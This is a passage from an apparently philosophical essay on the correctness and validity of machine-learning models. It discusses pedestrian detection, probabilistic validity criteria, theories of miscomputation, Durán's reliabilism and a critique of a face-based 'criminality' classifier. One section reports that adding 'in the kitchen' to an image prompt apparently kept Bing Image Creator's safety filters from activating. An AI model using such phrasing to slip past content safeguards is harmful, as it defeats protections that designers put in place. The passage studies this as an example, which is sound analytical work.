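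The experimental part of the criterion does not depend on which mathematical model one chooses, because the dummy test can show that the detector is unfit for emergency braking under any of them.

### Do the data fix the function?

The University of York's *Data suitability* (2021), a blog post about machine learning in cars, says that training data "encodes the desired functionality". It calls data suitable when the data neither under-samples relevant content nor contains unintended correlations. Tonderski, in a doctoral thesis on self-driving, writes that the quality and quantity of data and supervision limit how well driving networks perform, and that a seemingly small gain in safety often requires about ten times as much data and computing.

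But data alone cannot determine what a network does with a new picture. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning, like any formal method of induction, needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything. This view is supported by a theorem that Manganini cites for another purpose, which states that all supervised classification algorithms perform equally well on new inputs when averaged over all possible datasets. One algorithm can therefore outperform another on street scenes only because its built-in assumptions suit street scenes better.

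Developers' choices also enter through the loss function, as the following example, which is not from the published replies, shows. Let p be the probability that a blurred shape is a pedestrian, m the loss assigned to a miss, and f the loss assigned to a false alarm. Reporting a pedestrian has the lower expected loss when p × m > (1 − p) × f, or p > f/(f + m). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss for a miss is ten times the loss for a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Two detectors trained on the same pictures with these different losses should therefore disagree about a shape that has a 20% chance of being a person.

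Angius and Plebe say only that the function depends "much more" on the data, which is fair for a team that changes the dataset while keeping its architecture and loss function fixed. But the developers still state explicitly what they want when they write the loss function before training, so the contrast with coding is smaller than the first two steps suggest.

### Is a curated dataset a specification?

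Suppose a company will release its detector only if it finds the pedestrian in at least 99% of 10,000 labelled test images. Turner, quoted in the encyclopedia, counts something as a specification "when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". The release test has that jurisdiction because, if the detector scores 98%, the developers change the detector rather than the test. A detector that scores 99.2% would then be correct with respect to the test.

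Developers sometimes change the test because labels can be wrong. Chan, Li and colleagues examine such errors in driving data in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets and DNN-based detection*. Such changes do not disqualify the dataset as a specification, since Turner accepts that people also revise ordinary specifications that misstate what clients want.

The argument that the release test is a specification goes beyond the published replies, and it has a limit. The test allows any 100 misses in 10,000 pictures, so if 80 of the pictures show wheelchair users, a detector could miss all 80 and still pass. Angius and Plebe could accept that the detector is correct relative to its release test and still maintain that no standard of correctness exists for the pictures it will process on the road.

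Manganini reaches a similar position by distinguishing three things that people tend to conflate. The training data are a data artefact. The program that trains the network is conventional software, with its own specification. The learned model has every level of a conventional program except a functional specification, because its function is the output of another computation. Designers can encourage or discourage a behaviour by changing the data or the architecture, but they cannot directly permit or forbid it.

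Angius and Plebe's conclusion fits perception tasks such as pedestrian detection much better than it fits deep learning as a whole. It does not hold for the collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu. These networks had an existing table of advice to reproduce and written properties to satisfy, so when one network departed from both, it made sense to call it incorrect.

### What "fit for purpose" brings back

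The definition of fitness refers to "requested" variables, so someone has to decide which variables those are. It requires a model to represent some of them but does not state how accurately or how often. Without these thresholds, no experiment could show that the pedestrian detector is invalid. The dummy test can be passed or failed only because the example includes a speed and a braking rate, which determine the distance of 21 metres. The test would also need a limit on how many late detections are acceptable.

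Fitness for purpose therefore brings back a requirement, although this objection, too, is not from the published replies. The requirement applies to the detector as a whole, whereas a sorting program's specification determines whether each output is right. Engineers can express the requirement in metres and speeds without saying which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is an advantage for perception tasks.

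It also makes experimental validity very similar to ordinary engineering validation. Manganini describes the criterion as the notion of correctness most appropriate to machine learning, whereas Angius and Plebe present it as an alternative to correctness. The disagreement is partly about wording. In both versions, somebody must specify the intended use and its tolerances before the tests can count for or against the network.

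### Other accounts of function

The claim that a trained network is not an implementation depends on the intentional theory, and some philosophers think that networks get their functions in another way. Manganini discusses an argument by Hurshman, who starts from a theory that requires designers to have suitable beliefs about how an artefact does its job. Because many networks are too opaque for designers to have such beliefs, Hurshman concludes that networks have functions only in an evolutionary sense, through a history of random starting weights, training, validation and deployment. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* also draws on the idea that histories of learning or selection ground functions.

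On this view, a detector's function is to find pedestrians if training kept the weight changes that made it better at finding them. A detector that misses a pedestrian then fails to perform its function, even though nobody wrote a specification. Angius and Plebe's third step does not rule this out, because it concerns only intentional theories. The drawback is that training may select for something the designers did not want. If most pedestrians in the data are on zebra crossings, training may favour detecting the stripes.

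Manganini objects to Hurshman that machine learning and opacity are not the same thing, since some learned models are not opaque. Her larger argument is that intentional theories have the same trouble with conventional programs. She considers a specification that requires at least one of two traffic lights at a junction to be red at all times. The specification restricts red lights only if its author means red by the symbol "Red". Saul Kripke, in his reading of Wittgenstein, argued that no fact about a person settles what they mean by a sign. If he is right, no fact about the designer settles which function the traffic-light program implements.

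That would remove the contrast between coding and curing that Angius and Plebe rely on, because hand-written software would have no firmer standard than a trained network. However, Manganini assumes Kripke's premise, which philosophers still dispute. Her own solution, adapted from Buda and Primiero, bases correctness on agreement among an artefact's users.

### Can the detector still malfunction?

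According to the encyclopedia, a computational system malfunctions when it does not behave as specified. By this definition, a network without a specification could never malfunction in its task, which conflicts with how engineers talk. For example, *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) treats trained networks as software that contains faults, although a developer cannot point to one faulty line because the cause is spread across the weights.

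Manganini agrees that the learned model lacks a functional specification but still recognises three types of error. Design errors come from the data or the training program, such as an unsuitable loss function. A prediction error is a mismatch between the network's answer and the true label. A justification error is a right answer for the wrong reason. In her example, a classifier learned to tell wolves from dogs by the background because many of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. A detector that relied on zebra crossings would make the same kind of error, and testing it with dummies away from crossings would reveal this.

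Experimental validity is useful for judging the zebra-crossing detector, which is unfit for most streets, but of little use for judging a single missed pedestrian, because a model can be fit for its purpose and still make occasional mistakes. The vocabulary of dependability is better here, since a miss is a failure of the service that people intended, however well the model performs overall. Hardware faults are easier to classify. If a damaged memory chip alters a weight, the car is no longer running the network that its developers trained, and we can call this a malfunction without specifying what counts as a pedestrian.

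### What driving developers do

In practice, developers collect failures, retrain the network and test it again. Kognic's *Scaling curation for fleet data*, a vendor's account, describes a typical pipeline. The vehicle uploads scenes when triggered by events such as hard braking or heavy steering. These scenes are then filtered in the cloud by location, weather or type of event, and the interesting ones are sent for labelling.

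This is close to what Angius and Plebe describe, because developers compare the network with the world and change the data when the two do not match. It also resembles what the encyclopedia, following Viola Schiaffonati, calls an explorative experiment, in which people investigate how an artefact interacts with its surroundings without a theory of what will happen. Such a routine is good at finding faults, but it is not designed to show that a detector is valid for a stated purpose.

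Triggers such as hard braking miss some failures. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian whom the car passes safely, nobody brakes hard and the scene may never reach the developers. Comparing a new network with an older system in shadow mode cannot reveal a pedestrian whom both overlook. Finding these cases requires an independent record of who was in the street, such as human labels on a random sample of video.

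Curated test data can also give a misleading overall score. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz say in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* that driving datasets should represent uniformly distributed features for each use case. Suppose half the test scenes are at night but only a tenth of the driving is, pedestrians are equally common by day and by night, and the detector misses 1% of them by day and 5% by night. It will miss 3% in the test and 1.4% on the road. The balanced test is better for finding a weakness at night, but estimating failures in use requires the operational profile.

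If developers keep some of the new umbrella pictures out of training, success on those pictures after retraining is evidence that the repair worked. But retraining can change every weight, so the new network might overlook people on scooters whom the old one found, and developers have to repeat their earlier tests. If they use the same images after every cycle to choose between versions, the images gradually stop being a held-out test. Evidence of validity applies only to the version tested, so the version that goes into the car needs its own experiments, with scenes that were not used to choose it.

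## Validity as a match between model and world: Primiero, Manganini and Buda

Developers can test a pedestrian detector against its purpose only after somebody has stated that purpose, and the car's designers, its owner, a regulator and pedestrians may want different things. In *A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts*, Buda and Primiero (2023) define correctness in terms of what all these parties want. Their account complements Primiero's earlier one, in which each of six levels, from intention to physical execution, sets the standard for the next.

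In the newer account, each group that deals with an artefact forms a user level. Users include designers, programmers, regulators and customers, as well as compilers and operating systems. An artefact is pragmatically correct if and only if all the uses that these users make and request converge in the specification. The specification is a maximally consistent set of uses, so adding any other use would create a contradiction, and it changes as people's requests change.

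Manganini illustrates this with the two traffic lights whose specification requires at least one to be red at all times. A small hardware fault keeps one light red for a few seconds too long, so both are red at once, and pedestrians start using the gap to cross. The designer regards the delay as a glitch, but the pedestrians want it. Manganini concludes that the lights are working correctly, because two red lights satisfy the specification. This conclusion holds only if the specification leaves out the timing. But Manganini describes the light as staying red for longer than its specification established, so the designer could reasonably still call the delay an error.

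### Excel art and the ILOVEYOU virus

*A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) compares two unexpected uses of software, both from 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retiree, wanted to paint without paying for materials or graphics programs, so he made pictures with Excel's line and fill tools. Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila who could not afford an internet connection, wrote a virus that stole passwords. It arrived attached to an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU", sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book and affected 10% of internet-connected computers.

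In the older account, both cases are misfunctions, because the software did what its designers intended and also something they had not foreseen. Buda and colleagues think this misses an obvious difference, which appears in what happened next. Each case began as an idiosyncratic use that no specification included or excluded. It became an innovative use when other people took it up, and specialists then refined it. Digital artists developed new spreadsheet techniques, while hackers produced improved versions of the virus, which eventually had more than 25 variants. Finally, the software's makers released new versions that gave Excel better drawing tools but by default blocked macros (small programs inside documents) downloaded from the internet.

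A pragmatic miscomputation occurs when an artefact allows an idiosyncratic use that its specification explicitly disallows. The virus meets this definition, but Excel art does not. An unforeseen use is not in itself an error, so fewer things count as errors than in the older account.

The definition has the awkward consequence that the virus caused no miscomputation during the days when it first spread and did its damage, because nobody had yet explicitly disallowed its behaviour. The same behaviour became a miscomputation only after the makers prohibited it. In dependability terms, however, the theft of passwords was a failure of confidentiality from the start, regardless of the specification at the time.

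### Where errors arise in a learning system

This definition also requires a specification that can rule something out, and a trained network has no such specification for its main task. Buda and colleagues therefore classify errors by the part of the system where they arise. Manganini's three types, design, prediction and justification errors, come from this classification.

| Part of the system | Type of error | Example |
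|---|---|---|
| Training data | Design | Inconsistent or missing records |
| Training program | Design | A loss function that does not suit the network's output |
| Trained network | Prediction | Labelling a panda as a gibbon |
| Trained network | Justification | Recognising a wolf by the snow behind it |

Primiero, Manganini and Buda divide design errors into mistakes, which are inconsistent choices, and failures, which are incomplete ones. Binary cross-entropy is a loss function that expects a probability between 0 and 1, so pairing it with a ReLU output, which can exceed 1, is a mistake. Forgetting to set how many examples the program processes at a time is a failure, and the program may then crash or use an unsuitable default.

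An error can belong to two types at once. Language systems often use one network to turn words into numbers and another to process those numbers. If the first network gives two unrelated words similar numbers, this is both a prediction error by the first network and a design error in the second network's training data.

Buda and colleagues argue that prediction errors are inevitable. They rely partly on the theorem about averages over all possible datasets that Manganini also cites, but that theorem does not show that errors are inevitable on any particular task. A network that compares two whole numbers below 100 could be right every time. Their stronger argument is that the input may not fully determine the outcome. They write the outcome as Y = F(X) + ε, where F(X) is the part the input determines and ε represents everything the input leaves out. Two pedestrians may look identical to a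 car's camera, yet one steps into the road and the other waits. No detector can predict both correctly from the picture. The lowest error rate any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error.

They also point out that models with equivalent test results can contradict each other on individual cases. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on up to 10% of cases, which happens when they never err on the same case. A good overall score is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

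### A person holding a knife

Buda and colleagues add two types of error that depend on what people want from the system:

- An implementation miscomputation occurs when the training data, the training program, the network or its output badly implements the designer's intentions. An ideal unbiased distribution represents those intentions when the question is fairness, and the facts of the real world represent them when it is accuracy.
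- An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with the end user's instruction or with the information the user has.

They applied these definitions to Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, it produced realistic pictures of people of both genders and various races. When they asked for a person holding a knife, it produced cartoon-like male characters, one of them a tomato, all holding wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" to the prompt produced realistic pictures of people with knives.

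Buda and colleagues count the spoon and fork pictures as correct. They classify the first set of knife pictures as an instruction miscomputation because the user asked for a knife, and as an implementation miscomputation because of both the cartoon style and the lack of women. The kitchen pictures are also an implementation miscomputation, because men and women are unevenly represented.

The verdict on the kitchen pictures is weak, because Buda and colleagues show only four of them. If a generator drew men and women with equal probability, 62.5% of sets of four would still be uneven. The evidence about the other knife pictures is better, because such a generator would draw four men in a row only about 6% of the time, and Buda and colleagues report comparable results across 64 tests between August 2024 and May 2025.

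They attribute the wooden spoons to automatic safeguards against violent or racially biased images, and suggest that the phrase "in the kitchen" keeps the safeguards from activating. This is plausible, but their only evidence was the pictures. If they are right, the spoons also fulfilled the designers' intention to avoid violent images. The definition of implementation miscomputation omits this intention because it represents what designers want only by an unbiased distribution and the facts of the world.

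### When users disagree

In the kitchen example, the designers' wish and the user's request were compatible, since a picture of a cook with a knife satisfies both. But a user might want a realistic picture of a man threatening someone with a knife when the designers want the generator never to draw one. Refusing would be an instruction miscomputation, and complying would go against the designers. Because the requests do not converge, the generator is not pragmatically correct whatever it does. The definition also makes every refusal of a harmful request some kind of error, even when designers, regulators and most of the public want the refusal.

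Treating the specification as a maximally consistent set does not resolve such conflicts, because there can be several of these sets. Suppose pedestrians want both traffic lights to be red for five seconds in every cycle, drivers want this for no more than one second, and everyone wants at least one light to be red at all times. The first two requests contradict each other, but each is compatible with the third. There are therefore two maximally consistent sets, one containing the pedestrians' request and the other the drivers', and the definition of correctness gives no way to choose between them.

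People can also disagree about what a trained network's output should be compared with. Buda and colleagues consider a face recognition system trained only on pictures of men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. When the system then sees a man with feminine features, labelling him a woman would be false, but labelling him a man would depart from the pattern in the training data. They allow either answer to count as a miscomputation, depending on whether it is compared with the world or with the training data. In Manganini's version, the system controls entry to a workplace, and a user who wants it to treat people fairly will regard the misgendering as an error.

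Manganini relies on agreement among users to determine what a program is for, so its function is unsettled when they disagree. In the two cases from 2000, the software's makers settled the matter by promoting one use and blocking the other. Buda and Primiero describe well how standards change in this way, but their account gives a developer little help in deciding whose request should prevail. Buda and colleagues leave conflicts between groups of users to future research and suggest treating them with a formal system in *A Logic for Using Information*.

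They do mention one workable test: measure the distance between a system's outputs and a reference distribution, and report a miscomputation if that distance exceeds a threshold. The bias-detection tool BRIO uses this approach and has been applied to credit scoring. Someone still has to choose the reference distribution and the threshold.

### Three relations between a model and its target

The obvious reference for a model of the world is the world itself. Manganini and Primiero (2026), in *Defining Formal Validity Criteria for Machine Learning Models*, propose three validity criteria, from strict to loose, for how well a machine-learning model represents its target system. They start from relations that Primiero had already used for deterministic computer simulations. Manganini, whose thesis draws on their chapter, defines these relations by comparing the set M of behaviours that the model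 displays with the set T of behaviours of the target:

- Bisimulation: the model displays all and only the behaviours of the target, so M = T.
- Simulation: the model displays only behaviours of the target, so M ⊂ T.
- Approximate simulation: the model displays some behaviours of the target but also others, so M and T overlap.

Suppose a pedestrian at a kerb may wait, cross or walk away, and a traffic model represents this behaviour. If the model's pedestrians can do exactly these three things, the model is a bisimulation. If they can only wait or cross, it is a simulation. If they can wait, cross or pass through a parked van, it is an approximate simulation, which requires only one shared behaviour.

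Manganini's explanation of simulation seems to contradict the definition. It describes simulation as holding when the model "tracks all stepwise behaviors" of the target but not the reverse, which would mean that M contains T, whereas in the definition T contains M. The explanation is closer to standard usage in computer science. In *A verification algorithm for Declarative Concurrent Programming*, for example, one system simulates another if it can match every observable step the other takes.

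The direction matters in practice. Under the set definition, a model in which every pedestrian waits is a simulation, because real pedestrians do sometimes wait, but emergency braking tests that used it would never include a pedestrian crossing. Under the explanation, the same model would not count as a simulation because it omits crossing, while a model that included all the real behaviours and some impossible ones would count.

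### Adding probabilities

Trained networks differ from the simulations for which Primiero used these relations in two ways. They are nondeterministic, in the sense that they associate each input with a probability for each outcome. They are also opaque, so nobody can simply read their mathematical model from the weights. Manganini and Primiero therefore define weak, probabilistic versions:

- Weak bisimulation: the model displays only behaviours whose probabilities match those of the target.
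- Weak simulation: the model displays only behaviours that have at least the same probability as in the target.
- Weak approximate simulation: the model displays some behaviours whose probabilities match those of the target, but also others.

In the theory of concurrent processes, "weak" normally means that a comparison ignores unobservable steps. Manganini uses the word for the similar reason that people can only partly observe the states of these systems.

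The following numbers illustrate the definitions and do not come from the thesis. Suppose that real pedestrians at the kerb wait with probability 0.5, cross with probability 0.3 and walk away with probability 0.2. The table compares four models. The distance in the last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the real ones, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between outcomes for the two to match.

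| Wait | Cross | Walk away | Pass through a van | Relation to the target | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | Weak bisimulation | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Weak simulation | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Weak approximate simulation | 0.1 |
| 0.49 | 0.305 | 0.205 | 0 | None of the three | 0.01 |

The model in the second row never shows anybody walking away, but it meets a stricter criterion than the model in the third row, which is closer to the target. The model in the last row is almost perfect but meets none of the criteria, because it gets every probability slightly wrong.

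The definition of weak simulation causes part of this problem. Probabilities add up to 1, so a model can raise some of them only by lowering others. A weak simulation must give every behaviour it displays at least its real probability, so unless it matches the target exactly, it must omit at least one real behaviour. If simulation instead required the model to display all the target's behaviours, as in Manganini's explanation, only an exact match would qualify.

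A numerical tolerance of 0.01 for each outcome would fix the last row, because it would accept the near miss and reject the second and third models. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) studies relations with such a tolerance for systems that move between states at random, using a number ε to set how much the systems may differ. Small differences can accumulate over longer behaviours. If a real pedestrian keeps waiting each second with probability 0.90 and the model uses 0.91, the chance of still waiting after 20 seconds is about 12% in the street and 15% in the model.

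Manganini links weak simulation to underfitting and weak approximate simulation to overfitting. In ordinary usage, a model underfits if it is too simple to capture the patterns in its training data and overfits if it learns peculiarities of that data that do not recur. Neither depends on whether the model predicts impossible outcomes. A network that has memorised one pedestrian who waited may give waiting a probability of 1 in that situation. This is overfitting, but it meets the definition of weak simulation, since 1 is more than 0.5 and the network predicts nothing impossible.

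Manganini calls the proposal preliminary and leaves formalizing the validity criteria to later work. The definitions are short sentences rather than formulas, so a later version could change the direction of simulation and add a tolerance while keeping the basic idea.

### Does weak bisimulation require a perfect classifier?

Manganini also states that only a perfect classifier can achieve weak bisimulation. Suppose that at another crossing, 80% of pedestrians cross and 20% wait, and nothing in the camera image shows who will do which. One classifier copies this distribution by randomly answering "cross" 80% of the time and "wait" otherwise. It answers "wait" for a pedestrian who crosses with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and "cross" for a pedestrian who waits with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so it is wrong 32% of the time.

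Another classifier always answers "cross" and errs only 20% of the time, which is the Bayes error. The first classifier is a weak bisimulation of the target and the second is not, even though the second makes fewer errors. If a "perfect" classifier is one that reproduces the target's probabilities exactly, the claim is true but only repeats the definition. If "perfect" means making no errors, or as few as possible, the example contradicts the claim. The two meanings coincide when the outcome is certain.

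A network can avoid the extra errors by outputting a probability of 0.8 and leaving the choice of answer to a separate rule. Its probabilities then match the target, and its answers are wrong only 20% of the time. Engineers who apply the criterion to a classifier should therefore compare its probabilities, rather than its answers, with the target.

People usually want a traffic simulation or an image generator to sample randomly. If every simulated pedestrian did the most likely thing, the simulation would never show the 20% who wait. Weak bisimulation is therefore a more natural goal for systems that imitate a varied world than for systems that must give one answer.

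### Can anyone know the target's probabilities?

All these comparisons require the target's probabilities. Manganini and Primiero acknowledge that in machine learning the target system is no longer available to investigate. Researchers abstract its mathematical model through the trained network, which is itself opaque. Manganini adds that even in the deterministic case, the relations assume that people can model the target, though the target may be only partly observable.

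For events that recur under similar conditions, researchers can estimate probabilities by counting. If 20% of 1,000 observed pedestrians walk away, the true probability is likely within about 2.5 percentage points of that figure. Narrowing that margin to half a point would take about 25,000 observations. Counting can show that a model's probabilities are wrong but never that they are exactly right, so it cannot confirm that a model meets a criterion with no tolerance.

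Deciding which conditions are similar is harder. Suppose half the pedestrians at the kerb have seen the car and cross with probability 0.1, while the other half have not and cross with probability 0.5. A model that always outputs 0.3 is well calibrated, because that is the overall probability of crossing, but it is wrong about both groups. Each camera image is also practically unique, so nobody can count how often the same image is followed by a crossing.

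Developers can still compare models without knowing the true probabilities. A common measure is the logarithmic loss, −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. In the long run, the average loss is lowest for a model whose probabilities match the target's. For the pedestrians in the table, this minimum is about 1.030. The near miss in the last row scores almost the same, and the model with the impossible outcome scores about 1.168. The model that excludes walking away has an infinite loss as soon as one pedestrian walks away. Outside such examples, developers do not know the minimum, so they can rank their models but cannot tell from the loss how far the best one is from the true probabilities.

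*Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) takes another approach, treating a simpler model as valid wherever it leads to the same decisions as a model of high validity. Its example is a system for changing lanes on a highway. Suppose that a car must slow down whenever the probability that a pedestrian will cross exceeds 0.09. The true probability in the table is 0.3, and the model that never shows anybody walking away gives 0.4, so the car slows down in both cases. That model is valid for this decision, though it would be useless for predicting how many people stay near the kerb. The method avoids matching every probability, but developers would first have to establish the validity of the comparison model by other means.

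## Reliability without looking inside: Durán and the face classifier

Nobody knows the true probabilities for most of what networks model, so it is hard to confirm that a model matches the world exactly. The philosopher Juan Durán instead asks when a user is justified in believing a network's output. His answer, computational reliabilism, requires neither specifying the task nor looking inside the network.

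Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, adapts process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, someone who sees a bus in good daylight is justified in believing that it is there, even without knowing how eyes work. Durán holds that a person is justified in believing a computer's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time.

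For Durán, a reliable system is one that would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases nobody has tried yet. This standard is broader than reliability in the engineering sense. It also differs from correctness, because it tolerates occasional false outputs, and a person can be justified in believing one of them.

### Three kinds of reliability indicator

Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán judges a system's reliability by indicators outside the algorithm. He compares this to trust in a microscope, which rests on the optical laws behind its design, the skill of the observer and a scientific community that can judge what observers report. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19.

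The indicators fall into three types:

- **Technical performance** covers accuracy, error rates, data collection, choice of architecture and testing. For example, developers of a system that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** concerns how well the system incorporates accepted concepts, theories and expertise. BenevolentAI has a knowledge graph that links diseases, genes and drugs. Durán contrasts it with an imaginary version that proposes the same drug through "just a bunch of data analysis", which he thinks would give researchers less justification.
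- **Social construction of reliability** covers debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by a community. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The debate helped to settle for which patients the recommendation was acceptable.

Durán considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient, even when combined with good scientific practice. One of his examples is a network that predicted the risks of patients with pneumonia. It rated those with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate. But physicians tend to assume that such predictions compare patients who receive the same care, and the patients with asthma had received different care. A physician who sent them home based on the prediction could have harmed them.

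Durán leaves open whether the indicators make a system reliable or only help people recognise that it is. The second reading is easier to defend for social indicators, because a debate among physicians cannot change a network's outputs unless somebody then changes the network or how people use it.

### The dispute over transparency

The main rival view is that transparency justifies belief in an output. On this view, someone must show how the algorithm reached the output, and the user must have reasons to accept that explanation. LIME, a widely used explanation method, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single prediction. If a network predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

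Durán objects that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it. An accurate account of how a network arrived at "flu" may describe a network that is often wrong about flu. He illustrates the difference between the two views with a classifier that two computer scientists published in November 2016.

### Wu and Zhang's experiment

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang trained four classifiers to label photographs of faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal". They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. A program had collected the 1,126 non-criminal photographs from the internet. Of the 730 criminal photographs, 330 came from published notices about wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. Wu and Zhang removed the backgrounds, aligned the faces and reduced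 each picture to 80 × 80 grey pixels.

The best classifier was a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. Wu and Zhang retrained every layer of an existing design called AlexNet. Durán writes that they also modified its architecture, but according to their paper they kept it. They divided the photographs into ten parts, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. They ran the whole procedure ten times.

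The network classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly, so it was wrong about roughly 195 of the 1,856. For comparison, a program that always answered "non-criminal" would be right 60.7% of the time. Wu and Zhang also reported an AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, of 0.9540. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but AUC measures something else:

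AUC = P(s(c) > s(n))

Here c is a randomly chosen criminal photograph, n is a randomly chosen non-criminal one, and s is the network's score for "criminal". Ties count as half. An AUC of 0.9540 means the criminal photograph had the higher score in about 95% of pairs.

A network's AUC and its accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a network gave every criminal a score of 0.7 and every non-criminal a score of 0.6. Its AUC would be a perfect 1. But if it labelled everyone who scored above 0.5 a criminal, it would label everyone a criminal and classify only 730 of the 1,856 photographs correctly, or 39%.

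As a control, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and repeated the experiment. Average accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that overfitting could not explain the original result.

Durán argues that this network's classification of a man as a criminal does not justify believing that he is one, however accurate the network is. Whether somebody counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network contains no theory of crime connecting these to the shape of a face. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting data and adjusting settings. His misreading of the AUC does not affect this argument, which applies equally at 90% or 95% accuracy.

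### A simpler explanation for the score

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that the criminal photographs came from the police and the non-criminal ones from the internet. A network could use any consistent difference between the two sources to separate the groups without learning anything about criminals.

They demonstrated the problem with 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 faces from a general collection. A simple classifier trained on 60% of these pictures labelled 95.86% of the rest correctly. When they tried it on 689 pictures from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it labelled 63% of them criminal. The experiment imitates a study later than Wu and Zhang's that used mugshots and reported 97% accuracy. Wu and Zhang's criminal photographs were ordinary identity photographs, so the experiment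 shows how such an error can arise but does not prove that their network made it.

The random-label control cannot show whether the network learned from the faces or only learned to recognise the source of each photograph, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with both. A network that had learned only to recognise the source would also have fallen to about 50%. The control is weak evidence against overfitting too, because even a network that had memorised all its training photographs would get about half of the held-out ones right if their labels were random.

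Wu and Zhang later made a better attempt to exclude differences between cameras by adding random noise to the photographs. At the highest noise level, the network's accuracy fell to 76.88%. The noise may have lowered accuracy by hiding traces of the camera or by hiding details of the face. Simpler classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth lost less accuracy, so camera traces probably do not explain the whole result.

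But noise does not remove differences in expression or social background. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, say that most of the non-criminal photographs were official portraits for the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agencies. Some critics thought these men were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles but found the faces somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang acknowledged that they had not controlled for faint expressions or socioeconomic status, and they expected accuracy to drop if they controlled for socioeconomic status.

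Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a more convincing test would use photographs of identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record, or of two similar-looking people cropped from the same group picture. They doubt that any test could succeed, because the labels make little sense. If a developer had photographs of one man before he thought of a crime, while he planned it, after he committed it, in prison and after his release, the developer would have to decide in which of them he is a criminal, although his face does not change when he becomes one.

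### Does the example support Durán?

The example supports Durán's verdict on the classifier better than it supports his explanation. He presents the network as a technical success that lacked scientific grounding. But his technical indicators include how developers collect their data, and the experiment's data collection was weak. The example therefore does not show that a system can do well on all the technical indicators and still be unreliable. The pneumonia network is a better example of such a system.

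The contrast with transparency is also unconvincing. Durán describes Wu and Zhang's use of AUC as an attempt to justify the network by its inner functions, but anyone can calculate AUC from the scores and labels without seeing the weights, and accuracy is one of his own external indicators.

Wu and Zhang came closer to transparency when they used a separate method to find the facial features that best distinguished the two groups. On average, the criminals' upper lips were 23.4% more curved, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller. These figures do not show what the neural network used, but a sceptical reader who saw them would ask about facial expressions. Durán allows in a footnote that explanation methods might reveal that an algorithm ignores scientifically important features. So looking inside an algorithm can give people a reason to reject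 its output, even if it cannot justify believing that output.

### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that reliabilism takes into account the number of errors but not their severity. Suppose a face-matching system almost always identifies the right suspect but once places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. This mistake barely changes the error rate, but Humphreys thought it could be enough reason to stop calling the system reliable. He called such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors, or SIS-Errors.

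Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a real problem and proposes four conditions under which people can keep, suspend or revise their judgement:

- If the error may be random, run the system again under similar conditions. If it makes the same serious error in independent runs, the cause is probably systematic.
- If circumstances have changed, suspend the judgement until the original conditions return or developers adapt the system. A face-matching system tested on bare faces may fail when people wear masks.
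- If the system owes its reputation to an unsuitable indicator, adopt a better one when it becomes available.
- If an indicator was missing, let debate in the relevant community override the earlier judgement. For example, a drug-monitoring system called NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug abuser because it listed her pets' prescriptions under her name.

The rerun test has limited value for trained networks. Many always give the same output for the same input, so nearly all their errors recur and count as systematic. Rerunning can expose a temporary hardware fault, but it does not show whether the network would fail on one similar photograph in ten or one in a million. Testing the network on other photographs of the same person would be more informative.

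Durán uses the face classifier to illustrate the third condition. He suggests replacing its facial measurements with measures based on social, psychological or economic theories of crime. But a system that ignored faces would be a different system, and its success would not make the face classifier reliable. He also writes that no scientific debate followed Wu and Zhang's findings, although Wu and Zhang replied to critics and Bowyer and colleagues published a detailed rebuttal. That debate supports his case, since it went against the classifier.

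None of the four conditions specifies how serious an error must be, which Durán leaves to the relevant community. Dependability addresses Humphreys's objection more directly, because a system whose failures are too severe is undependable even if its error rate is low.

### Which cases does a reliability figure cover?

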